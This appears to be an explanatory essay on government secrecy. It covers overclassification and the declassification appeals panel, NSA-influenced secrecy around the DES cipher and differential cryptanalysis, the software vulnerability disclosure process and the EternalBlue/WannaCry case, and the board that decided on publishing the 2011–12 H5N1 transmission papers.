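A single appeal can contain many documents, so a few appeals can greatly affect a year's figures. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, and one of them, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, accounted for 18 of the 33 documents. "Released in part" also covers everything from one restored sentence to nearly a whole file.

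The 75% covers only appealed documents, which are unusual in ways that push the figure both up and down, so it is not the share of all American secrets that are unjustified. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a small group of researchers brings most of the appeals. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel ruled on 412 documents for the three people who obtained the most from it, and released 363 (88%) at least in part. Experienced researchers can pick out the cases that look weakest, which raises the share of refusals that the panel disagrees with.

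On the other hand, agencies release most of the material that is easy to declassify before the panel sees it. They release at least something in 92% of the reviews requested by the public, according to Goitein and Shapiro. In fiscal 2004 they fully withheld only about 5% of the pages they reviewed on request. The panel mostly gets what is left, where the case for secrecy should be strongest, and this lowers its rate of disagreement, though nobody knows which effect is larger.

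Appealed documents also tend to be old. One set the panel released in full in fiscal 2024 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. Its release means the information no longer needed protection, but officials in 1961 may well have been right to classify it. So the panel's record is better evidence that agencies keep secrets too long than that they were wrong to classify the information in the first place. The record also covers only excessive secrecy, because requesters don't appeal when an agency releases too much.

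Still, panel members who had read the documents disagreed with agencies, at least in part, about three quarters of the time. These members are hardly hostile to secrecy, since they come from the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Council staff and the National Archives. The CIA joins them when its own information is at stake. The panel decides by majority vote, so no single agency can block a release by objecting, though its head has 60 days to appeal to the president. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits majority voting with preventing continued overclassification. The process comes close to outside review because most members do not answer to the agency that made the decision. However, they all answer to the same president, and historians and scientists outside the government have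 no vote.

The panel is also slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal 2010 to 1,286 in fiscal 2019, and was about 1,200 in fiscal 2024. That year it received 34 new appeals, decided 14, and closed another 44 because they did not qualify or the requester had withdrawn. At that pace it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog.

### Why classifiers mark too much

Goitein and Shapiro blame lopsided incentives for overclassification. An official who discloses something sensitive risks punishment and public blame, while one who classifies something harmless almost never suffers for it, partly because nobody reliably checks who does it. Secrecy also lets officials carry out policy with less interference from Congress or other departments, and it can hide misconduct. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents on radiation experiments with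 human subjects if their release might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits.

A simple model shows how strong the first of these incentives can be. Let *p* be the chance that disclosing a document would do harm, *D* the personal cost to the classifier of being blamed for that harm, and *c* the personal cost of having classified something harmless. A classifier who cares only about these costs will mark the document secret when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

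*p* > *c* / (*c* + *D*).

If a harmful disclosure and needless secrecy would be equally bad for the official, the official classifies whatever is more likely than not to do harm if released. If blame for a disclosure would be 99 times as bad for the official as needless secrecy, the threshold drops to a 1% chance of harm. If needless secrecy has no consequences for the official, any chance of harm is enough. Real officials also care about the public and about doing their jobs well, so few will behave exactly like this. But the official who decides does not suffer the harm that needless secrecy does to everyone else.

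Millions of people with clearances could help correct such mistakes by challenging the markings on classified documents they see, but few challenges reach the appeals panel. The panel received one in fiscal 2024, from an employee or other authorized holder of information at the National Security Agency. It upheld the agency's decision but told it to mark more precisely which portions were secret. Employees who bring challenges have to question the judgement of a colleague or superior, and they get no reward for being right. After the 2006 audit, Leonard said the rules already provided for challenges, audits and penalties for unwarranted classification, but "They just haven't been used".

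Goitein and Shapiro propose changing the incentives for and against classifying information. Classifiers would fill in a short electronic form explaining each decision, inspectors general would make spot checks, and officials who repeatedly overclassified would face escalating penalties. Employees could challenge markings anonymously and receive a small cash award if they won. Derivative classifiers would not be punished for leaving ambiguous information unclassified. They suggest trying the scheme at one or more agencies first, because its costs are unknown.

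### The case for broad classification

Defenders of broad classification argue that harmless facts can be dangerous in combination. A delivery schedule, a list of spare parts and an engineer's travel dates may each be trivial, but together they could reveal where a weapon is and when it will be ready. Louis Turner's idea about plutonium and the Berkeley letter on neptunium were such a pair in 1940. Classifiers usually handle one fragment and cannot know which others an adversary has, so they have some reason to protect more than looks necessary. An outsider who calls a document harmless may not know what other information would make it dangerous.

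This argument can justify keeping almost anything secret, since nearly any fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. Critics can't easily test it, because the other facts are secret too. The appeals panel has tried to set a limit. When it reviews the lists of information that agencies want to exempt from automatic declassification, it asks whether each item is specific and what damage its release would do. The government also needs to combine facts itself, and the commission on the September 2001 attacks found that overclassification and excessive compartmentalization had made it harder for agencies to do this with scattered information about the threat.

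The 2006 audit found an extreme version of the practice, in which agencies had kept some harmless Cold War documents classified to hide other, more sensitive information. This had some logic, since a conspicuous gap can reveal a secret, as Flerov's reading of the physics journals showed. But Leonard called it a misuse of the system. Officials handling requests for information, and even his own auditors, could no longer tell which markings were real.

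Classifiers must also decide quickly. Someone sending dozens of emails a day on a classified network can't weigh the public interest in each one. Good classification guides would help, but of nine that the oversight office examined in fiscal 2024, only one met all the requirements, and three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgement. Poor instructions therefore cause some overclassification, and punishing the people who follow them would not fix it. Officials can remove an unnecessary marking later, but that helps little if they take decades.

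### Reform up to 2026

The National Security Council staff began overhauling the classification rules in 2022. The oversight office reported in August 2025 that the work had identified some important improvements but had produced no new policies. Meanwhile, agencies have been testing software on the backlog. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification, too many for people to review alone. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, made overclassification a priority in 2025 and has been following similar trials at the CIA and elsewhere.

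The most concrete change came on 17 August 2026, when the oversight office issued new procedures for the appeals panel. The panel still had over 1,200 cases, more than half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The panel can now vote to send such cases back to the agency. Under the office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026), an agency that failed to answer a request within a year then gets one more year. The cases stay on the panel's list, so requesters keep their place but may wait longer for a ruling.

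The notice also requires agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents and revise their classification guides to match, and the panel's staff will ask them to confirm that they have. Because derivative classifiers rely on those guides, one corrected entry could prevent the same mistake in thousands of new documents. It is too early to know whether agencies will comply. Unredacted observed in 2017 that the panel's good example had had no appreciable effect on some agencies.

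Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, argues that such changes are not enough as long as the executive branch writes its own rules. She wants Congress to define "damage to the national security" in law and to require regular audits. She would also require agencies to spend a sum equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification.

The Defense Department, the largest producer of classified records, introduced a system in November 2026 to help manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Earlier that year, it asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", which agencies restrict although it does not qualify as classified, as CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy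 power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. Under the proposal, requesters could not take such refusals to the appeals panel, which rules only on classified information.

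## Secret attacks on ciphers and software, 1974 to 2017

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and also protects American ones. The two jobs conflict whenever somebody finds a weakness in a product that both sides use. If the agency keeps the weakness secret, it may be able to read an adversary's messages, but Americans who use the same product stay exposed. The agency faced this conflict over a cipher for banks in the 1970s, then over academic papers, and over a flaw in Microsoft Windows in the 2010s.

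### The attack IBM kept secret

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. A team of about ten people designed a cipher, with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He revealed that by 1974 the team knew a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

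DES uses a secret 56-bit key to turn each 64-bit block of a message into another 64-bit block in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key, looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes, and uses the outputs to alter the other half. Someone who has a message and its encrypted version can't trace the steps between them for long, because unknown key bits enter every table in every round.

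Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following the difference between two messages. DES mixes message bits with key bits by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the two messages have bits *a* and *b* in the same position, and the key bit there is *k*. Then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

and the key has dropped out. An attacker who knows how two messages differ therefore knows how the inputs to a table differ, without knowing the key.

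The tables scramble these differences unevenly. For each table, 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference. For one difference in the first table, eight of the 32 pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. The attacker links likely differences from one round to the next, gets the target machine to encrypt a huge number of message pairs, and looks for a pair whose encrypted versions differ as predicted. Such a pair reveals information about the key.

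The IBM team chose the tables, and the connections between them, to make every such chain improbable. Under their rules, changing one input bit of a table had to change at least two output bits, and each table's four output bits had to feed six different tables in the next round. A difference therefore spreads, so that with one exception it involves at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Each table involved divides the chain's probability by at least four.

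The exception is a pattern that passes through three neighbouring tables in one round and none in the next. The team added a rule to make this pattern as unlikely as they could, which reduced its probability to 35/8192, about 1 in 234, for every two rounds. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who published the attack around 1990, used the same pattern. They needed it to hold for 12 rounds, or six times in a row, which has a probability of (35/8192)^6, about 1 in 160 trillion. They estimated that the attack would take about that many messages chosen by the attacker. A machine that encrypts a million bytes a second would need about 40 years to process them.

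Trying every key would take up to 450 times as many encryptions as the differential attack, but an attacker could run them on their own computers. Coppersmith considered the differential attack infeasible in practice.

According to Coppersmith, the team kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. The team could still protect banks and other DES users without explaining the defence, because it was built into the cipher.

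The secrecy left the designers of other ciphers unprepared for the attack. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL. Bert den Boer broke its four-round version in 1988 by comparing encryptions of related messages, and in 1990 Sean Murphy broke it using only 20 chosen messages. NTT had meanwhile lengthened the cipher to eight rounds, but Biham and Shamir broke that version too. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they also applied the attack to several other ciphers, including Lucifer, IBM's forerunner of DES.

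FEAL was weak partly because it had so few rounds. Biham and Shamir could break even DES in minutes on a personal computer when it was reduced to eight rounds. Still, NTT's engineers could have chosen better tables or more rounds if they had known what IBM knew. Anyone who used FEAL in the 1980s was vulnerable to whoever already knew the attack, including the NSA. The agency may have seen this as a benefit, but it has not said whether it ever used the attack to read messages.

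### A suspicion nobody could settle

Outsiders could see that the DES tables were not random. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and six colleagues worked out several of the unpublished design rules from the tables. But a deliberate pattern could be a protection or a trap door, a hidden weakness that lets its designers break the cipher. Only someone who knew the attack could tell which, so IBM could not dispel the suspicion without revealing the attack.

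People had some reason to be suspicious. The NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library. Losing eight bits made it 256 times easier to try every key. This short key was the weakness that mattered, and it had been public from the start. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

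The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the allegations and published an unclassified summary in 1978, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*. It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. The senators had access to secret evidence that the critics lacked, and because the full study was classified, the critics could not check the committee's conclusion.

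Biham and Shamir gave a better answer by rediscovering the attack, because once it was public, anyone could see that DES resisted it much better than it would have with random tables. Coppersmith was not a neutral witness, since he wanted to dispel the suspicion. But anyone can check the published tables against the rules he listed, so readers have to trust him only about when and why the team adopted those rules.

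The secret lasted about 16 years, more than twice the average life that the RAND study estimated for a software flaw. One case can't establish a rate, and this secret may have lasted so long because few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s.

The designers also missed linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui devised in the early 1990s. It needs less text and does not require the attacker to choose the messages. One of IBM's rules happened to help against it. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stronger version of the rule would have helped more, but did not recall the team using one. The omission did little harm because trying every key was still easier. But if the attack the designers knew about had been published in the 1970s, a larger community of researchers might have found linear cryptanalysis years earlier, and designers could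 have prepared for it.

### Asking academics to submit their papers

By the late 1970s, university researchers were publishing cryptography research that the NSA did not control. In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, received a letter warning that papers at its next symposium might break arms-export law. The letter writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some students' papers to make sure the universities would provide legal backing. A Senate committee found that the letter writer had acted on their own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

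The government also used its formal powers. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that describing the principles of the invention to anyone but federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not say why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests in the press.

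In 1980 the NSA went further and objected to research that had not yet been done. The National Science Foundation, which funds university science, had agreed to show the agency proposals in cryptography. After reviewing proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wrote that the probable results would seriously harm national security if published. The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required researchers to report anything that might need classification and to hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms.

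The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA. They rejected this partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

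None of them had sought a security clearance, so they never saw the evidence for the danger. They agreed to accept the need for some restraint as a "working hypothesis". This was a large concession, because the two sides disagreed about whether restraint was needed.

Under their plan, authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still publish after losing. This was a more independent check than Gregory Breit's wartime committee because the NSA's appointees could not outvote the others, although the White House and the agency still chose every member.

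Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent and argued against any restraints. Basic research in cryptography is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, so a reviewer looking for such knowledge would end up reading, and perhaps delaying, basic research too. Davida also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and that the agency would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

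The NSA based its case on how long its equipment stayed in use. In 1982 it still relied on some machines from soon after the Second World War, and it was designing others to last through 2030. A single paper might shorten the life of codes the agency could not quickly replace, or reveal to a foreign government that its own codes were weak. But American companies increasingly depended on electronic communications, and Wallerstein pointed out that too much secrecy could deprive them of the encryption they needed to prevent fraud and sabotage. In a study for the Commerce Department, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) favoured fewer restraints on private cryptography.

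The review stopped very little. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. This suggests that even the NSA considered most academic papers harmless, or that researchers did not send in their alarming ones. The scheme also suited an unusually small field, in which a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year and the agency had the expertise to judge them.

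The NSA worried most about missing a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, while a journal was already considering it. Biham and Shamir's paper on their attack was roughly of that kind. They worked in Israel, where American officials had little claim on their cooperation, so the scheme could not have ensured that the NSA saw their results early.

A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

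### The board that decides about software flaws

Government hackers often find flaws in commercial software, whereas a cipher like DES appears once in a generation. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. In 2010 the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker about such a flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military operations.

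Agencies did not follow the process for the first few years, the journalist Kim Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that the NSA internally reviewed the software flaws it held and did not bring them to the National Security Council. The public did not learn of the process until 2014, when the government denied a news report that the NSA had secretly used Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

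In November 2017 the White House published a new charter, under which the review board draws its members from ten parts of the executive branch: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and also provides the secretariat.

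An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five to say whether the decision affects them. If the members can't agree, the majority decides. A member who disputes the result can appeal through the National Security Council. If the board votes to disclose, the agency should normally tell the maker within seven business days. If the board votes to keep the flaw secret, it must review the decision every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw. The board can also choose an option in between, such as telling only selected organizations or limiting how the government uses the flaw.

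Under the charter, members should estimate how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether the maker could repair it. Members should weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and consider whether another method would serve the same purpose. They should also consider relations with companies and foreign governments. The charter describes disclosure as the right choice in the "vast majority of cases", and directs members to put the public's interest first unless the government has an overriding need for the flaw.

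This gives defensive agencies a vote, which DES users and FEAL's designers never had. But every member answers to the president, and no hospital or software company takes part, so it is not outside review. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can measure the risk at all. She told Zetter that even Microsoft finds it hard to know which medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code.

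Some flaws never reach a vote because agencies may exclude those they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from foreign governments under certain agreements, though they must report these to the board's chair. A seller usually asks for non-disclosure so that it can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may well have, which are the ones Americans most need fixed.

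### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former officials told them that it produced extraordinary intelligence, and that people at the agency had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. If the reported timing is right, the NSA had the flaw by about 2012, when, by Daniel's account, it still reviewed flaws on its own. The agencies responsible for defending American computers may therefore have had no say in the NSA's first decision to keep the flaw secret.

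In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing secret NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue, one of the tools, in April, and on 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself, locked their files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

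The security company Flashpoint (2017) noted that a second program, NotPetya, spread through the same weakness in June. NotPetya also had other ways of spreading. A former White House official put its total damage at more than $10 billion.

The victims of WannaCry could have protected themselves by installing the March patch. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, the victims would have had five years to install a patch instead of two months. Microsoft still supported Windows XP then, so XP users would have received the patch routinely. In 2017 they got one only after the attack had begun. However, attackers can use any patch to find the flaw it fixes, so telling Microsoft earlier might have led to some smaller attacks in 2012.

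The damage from EternalBlue was visible because the NSA had turned the finding into a working tool, which then leaked. People outside the government still can't be certain that keeping the finding secret was a mistake, because the officials who praised the intelligence from EternalBlue did so anonymously and the government has not published what it learned or prevented.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, argued publicly for keeping some flaws secret. He wrote that they let the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). If a state is hiding a weapons programme or planning an attack, a flaw in its software may be the only way to read its communications. Rivals will also go on using the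 flaws they have, even if the government discloses its own.

A board that takes both sides seriously has to make a comparison like this one. Let *v* be the value of using the flaw for another year, *q* the chance that somebody else gets hold of it during that year and uses it, and *L* the damage they would do that an earlier repair would have prevented. Keeping the flaw makes sense if

*v* > *qL*.

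If *L* is $1 billion and *q* is 5%, for example, another year's use must be worth more than $50 million. The agency that wants to keep the flaw knows *v* best and has a motive to exaggerate it, while *L* falls mostly on people outside the agency. EternalBlue also shows that *q* has to cover theft as well as rediscovery, and a thief can take many flaws at once. A board that considers each flaw separately can judge every risk small and still build up a collection that is very dangerous to lose.

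### What the public can check

Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented the charter as a response to critics who had called for more openness after the Shadow Brokers leaks. The charter made the procedure public but left the decisions secret. For years officials said only that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through the process, without giving the total.

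The first actual figure came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document that Senator Ron Wyden published around the end of the Biden administration. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws. It had reviewed 29 of them for the first time, and had kept the other ten secret after reviews in earlier years. The document does not give the number of flaws still kept secret. If the 90% rate held for new flaws, the board kept about three that year, so either the ten older flaws had built up over several years or the board had been keeping more than three a year.

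Even an accurate percentage would be weak evidence that the process favours defence. It would give a minor bug the same weight as a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue, and agencies have most reason to keep the flaws that give access to the most computers. Disclosure also protects users only once the flaw is fixed, and the government does not know how many of the 39 disclosed flaws software makers have fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

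Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with more figures, including the number of flaws that agencies excluded from review. An aide to Wyden told Zetter that even this report was too little for proper oversight. The public cannot learn how often agencies with an interest in hacking outvote those responsible for defence, or how many decisions come from an appeal. Only the duty to report is set in law, so a president can change the rest of the process and need only notify the committees.

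The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found from disclosure and attack statistics that AI was changing how quickly people find flaws and how quickly attackers use them. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Daniel argue that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to the government's process. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026), Ofonagoro reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green expects software companies to find and fix so many flaws with AI that governments run short of usable ones.

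These changes affect both sides of the board's comparison. If more people search with better tools, *q* rises and secrets become worth less. But if usable flaws become scarce, *v* rises for each remaining flaw, and agencies will fight harder to keep it secret.

The government has also begun a programme called Gold Eagle, which uses AI to help coordinate the response to flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said officials had oversold the programme, though it could help organizations decide which flaws to repair first.

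Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has traditionally given makers 90 days before it publishes. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). By contrast, the 2017 charter gives the government's board a year before it must review a flaw it has kept secret.

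## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The NSA could keep the flaw behind EternalBlue secret on its own authority. In late 2011 American health officials wanted to withhold parts of two bird flu papers, but they could only ask, because university researchers had written the papers and the journals *Nature* and *Science* were considering them. The officials relied on a board of experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first wanted the methods removed and four months later recommended publication.

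The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily between people. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

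### A board asked at the last minute

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. In 2006 it had convened experts to set priorities for flu research, and they asked for experiments on how bird flu might begin to spread from person to person. Robert Webster, a virologist on that panel, recalled that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*.

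In 2004 a National Academies panel led by the geneticist Gerald Fink had already named seven kinds of experiment that deserve close scrutiny. The bird flu projects included two of these, since they made a pathogen more transmissible and changed which species it infects.

Fink's panel had also called for a national advisory board, and the government set one up in 2005. By 2011 it had 22 voting members, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, national security and law, and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. The NIH managed the board, and some of the scientists on the board held NIH grants. In 2007 the board had recommended that researchers and their institutions report risky projects at the earliest stage, and that the government prepare ways to restrict publication. Scientists resisted new procedures, and officials largely dropped the matter.

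As a result, the NIH did not realize that the two groups had produced dual-use findings until the groups submitted their manuscripts. By then, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. On 12 October, eight board members received both papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, complained that they were discussing the matter "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

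### The first advice

On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the details that would let others repeat the work. Approved scientists and health officials would get the full papers. The members were unanimous, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The board had never before recommended restricting a paper. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on reviving the 1918 flu virus, and its acting chair, Paul Keim, later wished it had taken more time over them.

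The NSABB explained its reasoning in *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The members thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, since this made a pandemic a real possibility. But they feared the details would let others make such a virus. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, had at first thought redaction a slippery slope, but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the papers back once they were out.

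The ease of the work was also an argument against secrecy. Two groups had reached similar results by different routes, using well-known techniques, so another laboratory might soon do the same. But the NIH had paid both groups to answer the same question, so their success at about the same time is weak evidence of how soon an unconnected laboratory would have tried.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the NIH, accepted the advice in December and passed it to the authors and editors. HHS had no authority over the journals, and had once failed to dissuade another journal from publishing a paper that worried department officials, but both journals agreed to wait. Many leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also suspended such experiments and did not resume them until January 2013.

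### How the advice changed

In February 2012 the WHO held a closed meeting in Geneva, mostly of academic flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, a point not everyone had understood. The group recommended publishing both papers in full. The NIH then asked Fouchier and Kawaoka for revised manuscripts and called the board back to meet on 29 and 30 March.

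Eighteen voting members attended, and about 60 administrators, officials and non-voting members watched. The voting members read the revised papers in silence for two hours and questioned the authors, reportedly spending two hours on Fouchier. They also heard a classified security briefing and unpublished information about how the virus was spreading and evolving in nature, neither of which outsiders could examine.

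The members also learned that they could no longer choose the middle course they had first advised. It depended on the government giving the full papers to vetted experts, and Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told them that legal obstacles made this impossible to do quickly.

American export rules exempt "fundamental research", which scientists ordinarily publish and share. According to the Congressional Research Service, work loses that exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The authors may then need a licence to share the details with a foreigner, even one working in an American laboratory. Under freedom-of-information laws, however, an agency that holds an unclassified paper may have to give it to anyone who asks. Classifying the paper would prevent this, but the rules generally forbid officials to classify basic research.

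There was also a diplomatic obstacle. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses in return for some of the benefits of the research. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 was ruining poultry farmers, might stop sending samples if the United States kept the results from them. The board therefore had to choose between publishing each paper in full and not publishing it at all.

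The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper. His virus was a hybrid of bird flu and a milder flu strain, and it had not killed the ferrets. The board voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's paper once some scientific points had been clarified.

The majority concluded that Fouchier's altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so his paper would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They warned him to leave out any further information that would let someone combine the two properties. The minority thought the viruses he had already described seemed to have both. Relman said he had seen no new data suggesting the altered viruses were less virulent than the wild strain, and Keim said even the twelve members in the majority were uneasy about the uncertainty.

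The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccine strains. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They added that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so officials who looked for Fouchier's mutations might miss others that mattered more.

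The members had to choose between full publication and none, so the vote does not show that most of them preferred publication to managed access. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred to control access to some of the data. If all six dissenters and four of the twelve who voted to publish held that view, then a majority of ten to eight preferred managed access.

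*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's afterwards. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured publication. They announced that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper or limiting it to selected readers.

### Osterholm's charge and Patterson's reply

Osterholm had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who directed the board, that its agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had cared more about getting the government out of an awkward position than about weighing risks and benefits, though he did not allege a sinister motive, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). CIDRAP is Osterholm's research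 centre, but its news service also covered Patterson's answer at length in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

Patterson replied on 25 April that the only outcome the NIH had planned for was a rigorous discussion. She had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and could find no comment on it from Osterholm. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports Osterholm's complaint that the NIH did not invite several disinterested experts he had recommended. Patterson wrote that the NIH had received no such suggestions. Only their correspondence from before the meeting could show which of them was mistaken.

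Osterholm's best point was that the experts who told the board how hard it would be to repeat the work did similar research themselves, so restrictions on Fouchier and Kawaoka might later apply to them. Patterson answered that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and that they had discussed the question at length. But this does not explain why the NIH invited nobody from outside the field to advise the board on that question.

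Patterson's answer on surveillance was better, though incomplete. Osterholm had said that nobody working on the front line of H5N1 control spoke at the meeting. She pointed to an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official, who knew the subject but were not field workers. She also noted that Osterholm himself had presented some of the evidence he called missing, which concerned a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence.

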